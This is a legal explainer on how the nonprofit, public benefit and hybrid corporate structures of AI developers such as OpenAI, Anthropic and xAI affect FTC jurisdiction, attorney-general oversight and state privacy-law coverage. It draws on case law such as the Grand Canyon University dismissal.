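# How nonprofit and hybrid corporate structures change which rules bind AI developers

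## What legal forms do AI developers take?

In the United States, an AI developer's legal form under state law determines who owns it, who chooses its leaders, whose interests those leaders must serve and who may keep the money it makes. Most technology companies are ordinary for-profit corporations, but some of the best-known AI developers are not. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a charity still controls the company that now runs its business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of its board. Structures like these, which combine investors' money with a public mission, are called hybrids.

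A developer's legal form affects which laws apply to it, because legislators wrote many American laws with one kind of organization in mind. Some consumer and privacy statutes cover only for-profit businesses. Tax and charity law impose duties on nonprofits that ordinary companies don't have. Two developers that offer much the same chatbot can therefore be subject to different rules, enforced by different officials.

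### The forms and how they differ

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors. The directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care (to inform themselves and act prudently) and a duty of loyalty (to put the corporation's interests before their own). Stockholders profit through dividends or a rise in the share price. Each share usually carries one vote, but a charter can create classes of shares with more, which technology founders often use to keep control. SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, gives each Class B share ten votes. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes once its shares began trading.

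A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn more than it spends, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Because it has no stockholders to elect directors, its articles and bylaws specify who chooses them, and very often the sitting directors choose their successors. Directors of a nonprofit owe the same duties of care and loyalty as directors of a for-profit company, but they owe them to the corporation and its stated purpose.

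"Nonprofit" is a legal form under state law, while "501(c)(3)" is a federal tax status named after a section of the Internal Revenue Code. A 501(c)(3) charity pays no federal income tax on income from its exempt work, and donors can usually deduct their gifts. To qualify, it must be organized and run for charitable, educational or scientific purposes. The status does not change who chooses the directors. A nonprofit can also exist without 501(c)(3) status, as many clubs and trade associations do.

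OpenAI devised the capped-profit company and used it from 2019 to 2025, and no statute defines the form. OpenAI built it from limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners write most of the internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Investors, employees and the charity shared ownership, while the charity's board held control and owed its duties to the charitable mission. The structure capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that was to go to the charity. The operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", wording that *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) describes as unusual. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 ended the caps. Microsoft, venture investors, employees and the charity now all hold regular stock, according to Transformer's *What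 you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is like an ordinary corporation in most ways. Stockholders own it, elect its directors and take its profit. It differs in what the directors must consider. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In California law, "public benefit corporation" means a kind of nonprofit, but here PBC always means the for-profit kind.

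The last form is the purpose trust, in which trustees hold property for a stated aim rather than for the benefit of named people, as in most trusts. Nobody owns a purpose trust in the usual sense or draws a profit from it. The trustees take the place of directors and owe their duties to the purpose, and the trust agreement sets out who selects them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust. Its key asset is a special class of Anthropic stock that carries no right to money but generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

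### A developer is a group of entities

"OpenAI" and "Google" are brands that each cover a group of separate legal entities, and laws bind the entities. Each entity owns its own property, signs its own contracts and is responsible for its own debts, even when another entity owns all of it. When SpaceX bought xAI, it kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary. xAI had at least $12 billion of debt that it had inherited from the social network X. The corporate attorney Gary Simon told Teslarati that in a purchase of this type "no prior liabilities of the target necessarily become liabilities of the parent".

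OpenAI's group, reduced to its main parts, runs like this:

- OpenAI Foundation: a nonprofit corporation and 501(c)(3) charity, with no owners
- ↓ appoints all the directors of, can replace them at any time, and owns part of
- OpenAI Group PBC: the for-profit company that runs the business
- ↓ owns
- operating subsidiaries

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's stock, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from special voting rights that only it holds, not from the size of its stake.

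OpenAI's earlier ownership structure had more entities. Crouse wrote in September 2025 that the charity (then OpenAI, Inc.) owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. A separate holding company pooled the interests of the charity, employees and investors, and was the majority owner of the capped-profit company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest. A diagram's description on KidzSearch's *File:OpenAI corporate structure.svg*, a wiki mirror and a weak source, also lists an OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an OAI Corporation and an Aestas Management Company, LLC, each of which previously had another name.

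The Foundation and OpenAI Group are separate entities, so a rule about charities binds the Foundation but does not by itself bind the Group, and the reverse is true of a rule about businesses. This holds even though the two boards share most of their members. Under the 2025 structure, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, was at first to sit on the Group's board as well. Someone on both boards owes duties to a charitable mission as a Foundation director and a three-way balancing duty as a Group director.

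The OpenAI Foundation's finances are also separate from the company's. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year, its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpted. That made it the largest charity in the country by estimated assets, though almost all of its wealth depends on the value of the company it controls. It gave away about $41 million that year.

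Some rules apply to a whole group of companies. SpaceX recast its accounts for earlier years to include xAI and X because the same person had controlled all three. A statute can also cover companies under common control, but only if the legislature writes that into it.

### Who has which form in late 2026

xAI has changed its legal form more often than any other large developer. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a PBC. It dropped that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC's review of state records. The change went largely unnoticed, and a year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the PBC form.

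SpaceX then acquired xAI, effective February 2, 2026. Nevada filings suggest that SpaceX formed a temporary subsidiary and merged it into xAI's holding company, which survived, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026). In its June prospectus, SpaceX identified the holding company as X.AI Holdings LLC, formerly X.AI Holdings Corp.

Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the business then took that name in July. According to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, Musk said in October that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI. A new brand does not by itself change which entity owes a debt or a legal duty. The older name, xAI, is the clearest to keep.

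Two of these groups went public in 2026. SpaceX listed on June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June but had not decided when to list. Google and Meta have long been parts of ordinary listed corporations.

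The nonprofit developers are much smaller. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, develops the open OLMo models. Ai2 describes itself as a nonprofit research institute and a 501(c)(3) organization. It has no shares to sell, so it relies on other funding. According to GeekWire, major sources include the Fund for Science and Technology, an Allen family entity, and a five-year, $152 million project backed by the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia. EleutherAI, which has 15 staff, started in 2020 as a volunteer group on the chat service Discord and incorporated as a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. Incorporation made it a nonprofit under state law but does not establish its federal tax status.

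| Developer | Main entity and its form | Who chooses the directors | Publicly traded shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of the OpenAI Foundation, a 501(c)(3) charity | The Foundation | Confidential filing in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation | The LTBT elects a majority; voting stockholders elect the rest | Since November 2026 |
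| xAI | X.AI Holdings LLC, a subsidiary of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | At SpaceX, the stockholders, among whom Musk holds most of the votes | SpaceX's, since June 2026 |
| Google | Google LLC, a subsidiary of Alphabet Inc., an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's stockholders | Alphabet's |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc., an ordinary corporation | Its stockholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Yes |
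| Ai2 | Nonprofit institute and 501(c)(3) charity | Whoever its governing documents name | None exist |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit research institute | Whoever its governing documents name | None exist |

### When a rule binds, and what an attorney general does

Whether a rule constrains an AI developer depends on whom it covers, what it requires, and who can enforce it. Suppose a charity's articles commit it to developing AI safely, but its directors approve a release they know to be reckless. The articles cover the charity and require loyalty to its stated purpose, but the commitment has no effect unless someone with standing (the legal right to bring that particular claim to court) acts. A user harmed by the product generally lacks standing to enforce the articles, though the user may have other claims.

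For charities, standing belongs mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, and the public it serves is too large and indefinite to sue for itself. In California, section 12598 of the Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting the assets they hold. The California Department of Justice's Charitable Trusts Section investigates charities and fundraisers and takes them to court if they misuse charitable assets or raise money by fraud. A charity's directors still make its decisions, and the state steps in when it believes they have strayed from the charity's purpose or wasted its assets.

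These powers gave two attorneys general a say over OpenAI that they would not have had over Meta. The charity is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, so both states examined OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection. California's, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court and had won concessions on charitable assets and safety. If Meta had reorganized its AI business, an attorney general could still have enforced consumer protection law against it, but would have had no charitable purpose to protect.

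### Two readings of hybrid structures

One view of hybrid structures is that they let developers get around rules. On this view, a developer gains the tax exemption, public trust and donated money of a charity, then uses them to build a business that competes with companies that never had such help. Musk and xAI, which compete with OpenAI, made a version of this argument in a federal court in California, calling OpenAI's "abuse" of its nonprofit structure "fundamentally anticompetitive" (MLex, *OpenAI 'abuse' of nonprofit status in US 'fundamentally anticompetitive,' Musk says*). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group with no competing product, made a related complaint. According to Crouse, it called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp of the for-profit" and asked the attorneys general to dissolve it. If this view is right, we would expect enforcement gaps, meaning conduct that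 would break a rule if an ordinary company did it, but that no one can act against because of the developer's legal form.

On the other reading, the structure is a restraint that the developer has placed on itself. An ordinary company can drop a safety promise when it becomes expensive, but a developer that lets a charity or trust choose its directors has given someone else the power to object. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the company's arrangement the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", and Anthropic presents its PBC status as consistent with its commitment to safety. Both companies have an obvious interest in saying so. A binding safety commitment would bear out their claims, meaning a promise about safety that someone outside management has the legal right, the information and the means to enforce.

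Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, warned before the final deal that directors of the new public benefit corporation would have no duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests. After the deal closed, the campaign said the OpenAI Foundation had real powers, including approval rights over safety and security decisions and the power to halt a model's release. It added that how OpenAI used the new structure might matter more than the structure's legal terms, and it proposed five indicators to watch over the following year.

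## Can the Federal Trade Commission act against a nonprofit AI developer?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that a charity controls, and it can act against a public benefit corporation as it would against any other business. It probably can't use its main consumer protection power against a genuine charity that develops AI itself. Courts have disagreed for decades about how far the FTC may look beyond a nonprofit's paperwork to decide whether the nonprofit is genuine.

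### Section 5 and the definition of "corporation"

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A developer that promises not to train its models on users' conversations, but does so anyway, has probably deceived them. Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, so no one can enforce it against a developer outside the agency's jurisdiction.

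Section 5 applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations". Section 4 of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), defines a corporation as a company, trust or association, with or without shares, that is "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of ...". A nonprofit therefore falls outside the definition if it is not organized for its own profit or that of its members, but not merely because it has no stockholders.

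Congress chose those words in 1914 with some nonprofits in mind. The first House and Senate versions of the bill covered only companies that had shares and were organized for profit. Joseph Davies, the federal commissioner of corporations, warned the bill's sponsor that trade associations often called themselves nonprofit while serving as "convenient vehicles" for fixing prices. Congress then widened the definition but didn't specify which nonprofits it meant to include.

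### How the appeals courts drew the line

In the 1960s, the FTC accused a nonprofit blood bank in Kansas City, a hospital association and a group of pathologists of working together to shut out two commercial blood banks. It argued that a nonprofit carries on business for its "own profit" whenever it charges for its work and may keep the surplus to sustain or expand itself, a reading that would have covered nearly every solvent charity in the country.

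The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument. Judge Matthes (1969), in *Community Blood Bank of Kansas City Area Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, wrote that "profit" had its ordinary meaning and that the FTC had to prove its own jurisdiction. The blood bank and the association had never passed money to members, directors or officers, and on dissolution their assets had to go to other nonprofit purposes. But Matthes also wrote that a nonprofit charter alone was not enough for an exemption, and that these organizations were exempt because they were charities in fact as well as in law. He quoted with approval a dissenting FTC commissioner, who had accepted that the agency could pursue a nonprofit that was "the tool of corporations organized for profit".

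The FTC had more success against professional associations. The American Medical Association (AMA), a nonprofit corporation, had ethical rules that restricted how doctors could advertise. It also lobbied for laws that might increase doctors' income and advised doctors on insurance. The Second Circuit held in *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (Bonsal, 1980) that these business activities brought the AMA under the FTC Act even if they were secondary to its charitable and social work.

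In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC had jurisdiction over a nonprofit association of some 19,000 dentists, which offered its members insurance and financing on good terms through for-profit subsidiaries. An association did not have to devote all of its activity, or even a minimum share, to its members' profits, but the economic benefit to them had to be real and fairly direct. Justice Souter's opinion added that a nonprofit serving its members' interests might be more dangerous than an openly commercial group because it "would enjoy the screen of superficial disinterest."

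The dentists' case concerned profits for a nonprofit's members. In a footnote, the Court expressly declined to decide whether the FTC could act against nonprofits that have no profit-seeking members but run annual surpluses, do a lot of business or compete with for-profit companies. A nonprofit laboratory that sells access to its models could do all three.

### Grand Canyon University

The FTC's latest attempt to reach a nonprofit without profit-seeking members involved a university. Tushnet summarizes the alleged facts in *FTC lacks jurisdiction over nonprofits, even sham ones, court rules*, and they look much like what critics fear from hybrid AI developers. Grand Canyon Education (GCE), which became publicly traded, bought the university in 2004 and ran it for profit. In 2014 it chartered a nonprofit corporation, and in 2018 it transferred the campus and trademarks to that nonprofit, now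 called Grand Canyon University (GCU).

GCU agreed to pay GCE more than $870 million plus 6% annual interest. It also agreed to pay 60% of its adjusted gross revenue for services, including marketing, that it could not buy from anyone else. Brian Mueller was both president of the university and chief executive of the company, and part of his pay depended on the company's financial results. Advertisements said GCU had gone "Back to Non-Profit Roots". Mueller said in 2018 that the nonprofit label was "a tremendous advantage", because GCU could now recruit in high schools that had kept it out.

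The FTC sued GCU, GCE and Mueller, alleging that they had deceived students about the university's nonprofit status and the cost of its doctoral programs, and had broken telemarketing rules. To bring GCU within the Act, the FTC (2024) alleged that GCE and Mueller had organized it to advance their own business and financial interests, despite the charitable purposes stated in its articles of incorporation.

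In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona dismissed GCU from the case, and it later restated its reasoning in *Federal Trade Commission v. Grand Canyon Education Incorporated et al*. The FTC had dropped any claim that GCU operated for its members' profit, and neither GCE nor Mueller was a member. The remaining question was whether GCU operated for its "own" profit, and the judge declined to read those words to include the profit of insiders and related companies. Under tax law, a charity loses its exemption if its earnings benefit insiders, but Congress put no such test in the FTC Act. The judge called the question debatable. No federal appeals court had accepted the FTC's theory in a published opinion, though trial courts had been more receptive. In 2004, for example, a judge in Maryland let the FTC proceed against AmeriDebt, a credit counseling nonprofit that the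 agency accused of operating as a business.

The judge also noticed that section 4 covers entities "organized" for profit and doesn't mention how they are operated. GCU had not relied on this distinction, so he did not decide the case on it. If another court adopted it, a nonprofit's founding documents could protect it from the FTC almost regardless of its conduct.

In September 2024 the FTC amended its complaint to allege that GCU had been organized for its own profit as well as GCE's, and that it had used its earnings to buy property, build reserves and increase its net assets by more than $125 million. This revived the theory that had failed in the blood bank case. When the judge asked what would stop the FTC from suing any university with a surplus, its lawyer answered that "there is no backstop to that". The judge took the lack of a limit as strong evidence that the theory was wrong.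 He added that the FTC could not fix the theory by combining it with GCE's and Mueller's gains, which already didn't count. In March 2025 he dismissed GCU again, this time without permission to amend.

The claims against GCE and Mueller survived the first ruling. According to Tushnet, even claims about statements on GCU's own website stayed in the case, because the FTC alleged that GCE prepared all the marketing. But the FTC dropped the remaining claims on August 15, 2025. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025) called the case "a lost cause". They cited the two dismissals, GCU's victory in a related court case against the Department of Education, the department's cancellation of a large fine, and the Internal Revenue Service's confirmation that GCU was a 501(c)(3) organization.

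Grand Canyon University's *FTC lawsuit vs. Grand Canyon dismissed against all parties* (2025) described the result as full exoneration. That goes too far, since no court decided whether the advertising had misled students. The jurisdictional ruling also has limited weight as precedent, because it came from a single trial judge, doesn't bind other courts, and the case ended before an appeals court could review it.

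### One false promise, four developers

Suppose four developers promise never to train their models on users' private conversations, and all four break the promise. They differ only in legal form.

The FTC's authority is clearest over a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC has stockholders who expect a profit, so it meets the definition of a corporation in section 4 of the FTC Act. Its duty to weigh a public purpose doesn't exempt it, because nothing in section 4 requires a company to pursue profit alone. The FTC could sue Anthropic or OpenAI Group PBC just as it could sue Meta.

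The FTC's jurisdiction over a capped-profit company like OpenAI's former one is almost as easy to establish. That company was a limited liability company, and section 4 covers companies with or without shares. Its investors could also earn a profit of many times their money, even though their returns were capped. An argument that its operating agreement put the charitable mission ahead of returns might not exempt it. The AMA lost although its business activities were arguably secondary, and in the dentists' case the Supreme Court refused to set a minimum share of activity that must serve members' profit.

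When a charity controls a company, the FTC's options depend largely on which of them made the promise. If the company made it, the FTC can sue the company, and the charity's control is no defense. If the charity made it on the company's behalf, the FTC could still pursue the company for its own part in the deception, as it did with GCE. Suing the charity is harder, and the FTC would have two main theories.

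One theory is that the charity is a sham that exists to enrich private parties. The blood bank decision leaves room for this theory and the AmeriDebt ruling supports it, but the Grand Canyon judge rejected it where the private parties were not members of the nonprofit. The disagreement matters for the OpenAI Foundation because Microsoft and other investors profit as stockholders of OpenAI Group, not as members of the Foundation. Under the Grand Canyon reasoning, the FTC could not sue the Foundation even if it proved that the Foundation served those investors. The Foundation's $167 billion in assets also would not count as its "own profit" if it had to devote them to its mission.

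The other theory is common enterprise. Courts sometimes treat related companies as one business if they share control, staff, offices or money, and hold each responsible for the others' deception. A charity and a company with mostly the same directors would have some of these features. But courts developed the doctrine to decide who is liable, and it's not clear that it can give the FTC jurisdiction over an entity that section 4 excludes. A judge who read the definition as strictly as the Arizona court did would probably rule that it can't. This may matter little in practice, because a court order against the company would also bind a charity that knew of the order and helped the company violate it.

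A standalone nonprofit lab is the developer most likely to fall outside the FTC's authority. It has no stockholders, and if its staff draw ordinary salaries, no insiders take profits either. The FTC could argue that the lab is covered because it competes with for-profit developers. The Supreme Court left that possibility open in 1999, but no appeals court has gone that far. An employee who personally made the false promise might still be liable as a "person". The lab itself falls into an enforcement gap under Section 5, although a state attorney general may be able to sue it under state consumer protection law.

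A nonprofit whose members are AI companies is more like the dentists' association than like Ai2. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. To act against it, the FTC would need to show that the Forum gave its members a direct economic benefit.

### Whom the FTC has pursued

The FTC's dealings with AI developers so far fit this analysis, though none has tested it in court. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, the agency had sent to OpenAI. The demand covered the company's handling of personal data and its response to false statements its models generated about real people. OpenAI was then a charity with a capped-profit subsidiary.

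Fifteen months later, the FTC had brought no public case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, then filed its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) with the agency, accusing OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices under Section 5. EPIC described the charity as part of OpenAI but listed only two respondents, OpenAI GP LLC (the managing company) and OpenAI Global, LLC (the capped-profit company). Leaving out the charity avoided any argument about whether the FTC had jurisdiction over it.

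In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, and how they limit harm to children and teenagers. It addressed OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of OpenAI's operating subsidiaries, rather than the nonprofit. The other recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, Snap and X.AI Corp. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Section 6(b) uses the same categories of persons, partnerships and corporations as Section 5, so a true charity could have objected to an order, but all seven recipients were businesses.

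The 2026 investigation is more serious. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 30 that the FTC would examine risks to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI firms. Technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord at the White House the day before. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the news also came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed AI security incidents.

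Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi's *Scoop* (2026) broke the story for Axios, and an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relayed further details from Axios, most of them from one unnamed source. The FTC sent the subpoenas on October 14. Each ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

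Press accounts refer to the recipients by brand name rather than legal entity. This makes little difference for Anthropic, because Anthropic, PBC is the main company. At OpenAI, a demand could go to OpenAI Group PBC, an operating subsidiary or the Foundation, and the FTC's power to sue is doubtful only for the Foundation.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the developers told customers with what they did. If a company advertises a safeguard that it doesn't have, and the safeguard matters to customers, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive. Section 5 can therefore make some voluntary safety promises enforceable. It applies to ordinary companies and PBCs alike, but less reliably to charities, whose promises the public may be most inclined to trust. A developer can usually avoid a deception claim by promising less, though, and a vague commitment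 to benefit humanity would be very hard to prove false.

The investigation also involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC can seek METR's records without having jurisdiction to sue it. The agency can issue civil investigative demands to any "person", which Congress defined for that purpose to include associations and other legal entities, so it can collect evidence from a charity about someone else's conduct. A nonprofit lab that is immune from a Section 5 suit may still have to hand over its documents.

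### Rules that share the limit, and rules that don't

Some other federal rules depend on the FTC's reach under Section 5. The most important for AI developers is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It requires operators of commercial online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the operator knows that the user is a child. COPPA excludes any nonprofit that Section 5 would not cover. Such a nonprofit could therefore offer a tutoring chatbot to eight-year-olds without following COPPA, while OpenAI Group or Anthropic could not. The Grand Canyon dispute matters here too, because a sham nonprofit gets the exclusion only if a court would find that Section 5 does not cover it.

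The FTC's telemarketing rules have the same limit. Once the Arizona judge decided that GCU was not a corporation under the FTC Act, the telemarketing claims against it failed as well, but the claims against GCE, which made the calls, went ahead.

The FTC applies the Health Breach Notification Rule regardless of the jurisdictional tests in the FTC Act. The rule covers companies and nonprofits that keep personal health records for consumers but are not subject to the main federal medical privacy law. A nonprofit lab might fall under it if it offered a health assistant that combined a user's medical records with data from a fitness tracker. The lab would then have to notify the users and the FTC if someone obtained those records without permission or if the lab shared them without the user's authorization. It would not have to do so for ordinary chat logs, so the rule covers only a small part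 of what a privacy promise might cover.

Merger law also applies to nonprofits. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Its ban on buying another company's stock covers any "person" in commerce, while its ban on buying assets covers only persons "subject to the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission". In *FTC v. University Health* (1991), the Eleventh Circuit held that the FTC could challenge a nonprofit hospital's purchase of assets because the Clayton Act gives the agency authority separate from the FTC Act, which the court accepted did not let the agency regulate nonprofits. A charity that bought a rival AI lab could therefore face an FTC merger challenge, even if the agency could not act against the charity's false advertising.

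### Proposals to end the exemption

The FTC has repeatedly asked Congress for authority over nonprofits, and two privacy bills would have granted part of it. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have applied its privacy duties to nonprofits and let the FTC enforce them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would also have covered most nonprofits. The committee canceled a planned vote on it that June, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

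Under either law, the standalone lab would have owed its users much the same duties as a PBC, which would have settled the example of the broken privacy promise. But both would have kept the profit test in section 4, so the FTC might still have been unable to act against a nonprofit's deception on other subjects, such as a model's safety. Any bill to change this that is still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

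## Which state privacy and consumer protection laws cover nonprofits?

Congress has not passed a general privacy law, so a nonprofit AI lab's privacy duties depend largely on where its users live. At the start of 2026, 20 states had comprehensive consumer privacy laws, which cover personal data in most industries. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont then brought the total to 24, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. Eight of the 24 laws cover nearly all nonprofits, and Alabama's covers the larger ones. The other 15 generally do not cover nonprofits.

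The laws give people similar rights. TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, a guide by the law professor Daniel Solove, lists rights to know what data an organization holds and to get a copy, correct it or delete it. Most of the laws also let people opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated profiling. Most require an organization to get consent before it uses sensitive data, such as a health diagnosis.

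### How the 24 laws treat nonprofits

| Treatment of nonprofits | States |
|---|---|
| No general exemption | Colorado, New Jersey |
| Exemptions only for a few specialized nonprofits or activities | Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota, Montana, Oregon, Vermont (from January 2028) |
| Exemption for small nonprofits that do not sell personal data | Alabama (from May 2027) |
| Broad exemption, or coverage of for-profit businesses only | California, Connecticut, Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana (from January 2027), Nebraska, New Hampshire, Oklahoma (from January 2027), Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia |

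Neither the Colorado Privacy Act (Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-1-1301 et seq.) nor New Jersey's privacy act (N.J. Stat. § 56:8-166.4 et seq.) exempts nonprofits as a class. However, according to Foley's *U.S. State Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law Comparison* (2026), each law applies only to organizations that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, or at least 25,000 if they also make money or get discounts by selling personal data.

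The narrow exemptions would not help an AI lab. Minnesota, Montana and Vermont exempt nonprofits set up to detect and prevent insurance fraud. Delaware has a similar exemption and also exempts some data that nonprofits hold about victims of abuse and violent crime. Maryland exempts nonprofits that process data solely to help investigate insurance crime or to help first responders in a catastrophe. Oregon adds an exemption for the noncommercial work of nonprofits that supply radio and television programs.

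More states have begun to cover nonprofits. In December 2024, Wiley Rein's *New State Privacy Laws May Apply to Nonprofit Organizations* listed only four states whose laws did not exempt 501(c)(3) organizations: Colorado, Delaware, New Jersey and Oregon. Maryland's and Minnesota's laws took effect in 2025. Nine states amended their laws that year, according to JD Supra's *Data Privacy in 2026*, and Montana's amendment removed most of its nonprofit exemption. *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High-Risk Activities* (Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz, 2026) reported significant changes in Virginia, Maryland and Connecticut in 2026, but the 2026 amendments that Solove describes concern other subjects, such as Virginia's ban on selling location data.

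Of the four newest laws, Louisiana's and Oklahoma's exempt nonprofits, while Vermont's covers nearly all of them, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). Vermont will also require organizations to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Alabama exempts nonprofits with fewer than 100 employees, but only if they do not sell personal data, according to Mondaq's *Roll Tide Alabama Rolls Out Its Consumer Privacy Law* (2026). EleutherAI, with its staff of 15, would be exempt if it sold no personal data. None of the four laws is in force yet, so in December 2026 an ordinary nonprofit lab can fall under at most seven state laws.

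A lab's federal tax status can also affect whether a state law covers it. Wiley Rein found that fewer of the laws have a clear exemption for other tax-exempt groups, such as trade associations, than for section 501(c)(3) charities. A nonprofit without charitable status therefore can't assume that a charity's exemption applies to it.

Maryland's privacy law, which covers nonprofits, has the strictest limits on data use of any state, according to Solove. Without a user's consent, an organization may process only the data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the service the user requested. It may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, even if the user consents. A lab would probably struggle to justify training a new model on a Maryland user's conversations about an illness, whether or not the lab was a charity.

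### California's control-and-branding rule

California's Consumer Privacy Act applies to a "business", which section 1798.140 of the Civil Code defines in several parts. The main part covers an entity that someone has organized or operates "for the profit or financial benefit of its shareholders or other owners". The entity must also do business in California, decide how and why to process consumers' data, and meet at least one of three size tests:

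- annual revenue above $26.625 million
- buying, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 residents or households each year
- earning at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data

A genuine charity does not meet the profit test because it has no owners. A sham charity is a harder case. Unlike the federal definition of a corporation, the California definition expressly covers how an entity operates as well as how it was organized. But it refers to "owners", so a court would have to decide whether insiders who take a nonprofit's money count as owners when they hold no shares.

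Another part of the definition has no profit test. It covers any entity that controls or is controlled by a covered business, if the two have common branding and the business shares consumers' personal information with the entity. A charity that meets these conditions is a "business" under the act.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC because it appoints all of the company's directors, and the statute defines control to include control "in any manner" over the election of a majority of directors. The Foundation probably also meets the common branding test, because both entities use the name OpenAI. That test requires a shared name or trademark that would lead the average consumer to understand that the entities are commonly owned.

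The remaining condition depends on what data the Foundation receives. If OpenAI Group sent the Foundation's safety committee identifiable users' conversations after a dangerous incident, it would be sharing personal information with the charity, in the ordinary sense of "sharing." Sending statistics that could not be linked to particular people would not count as sharing personal information.

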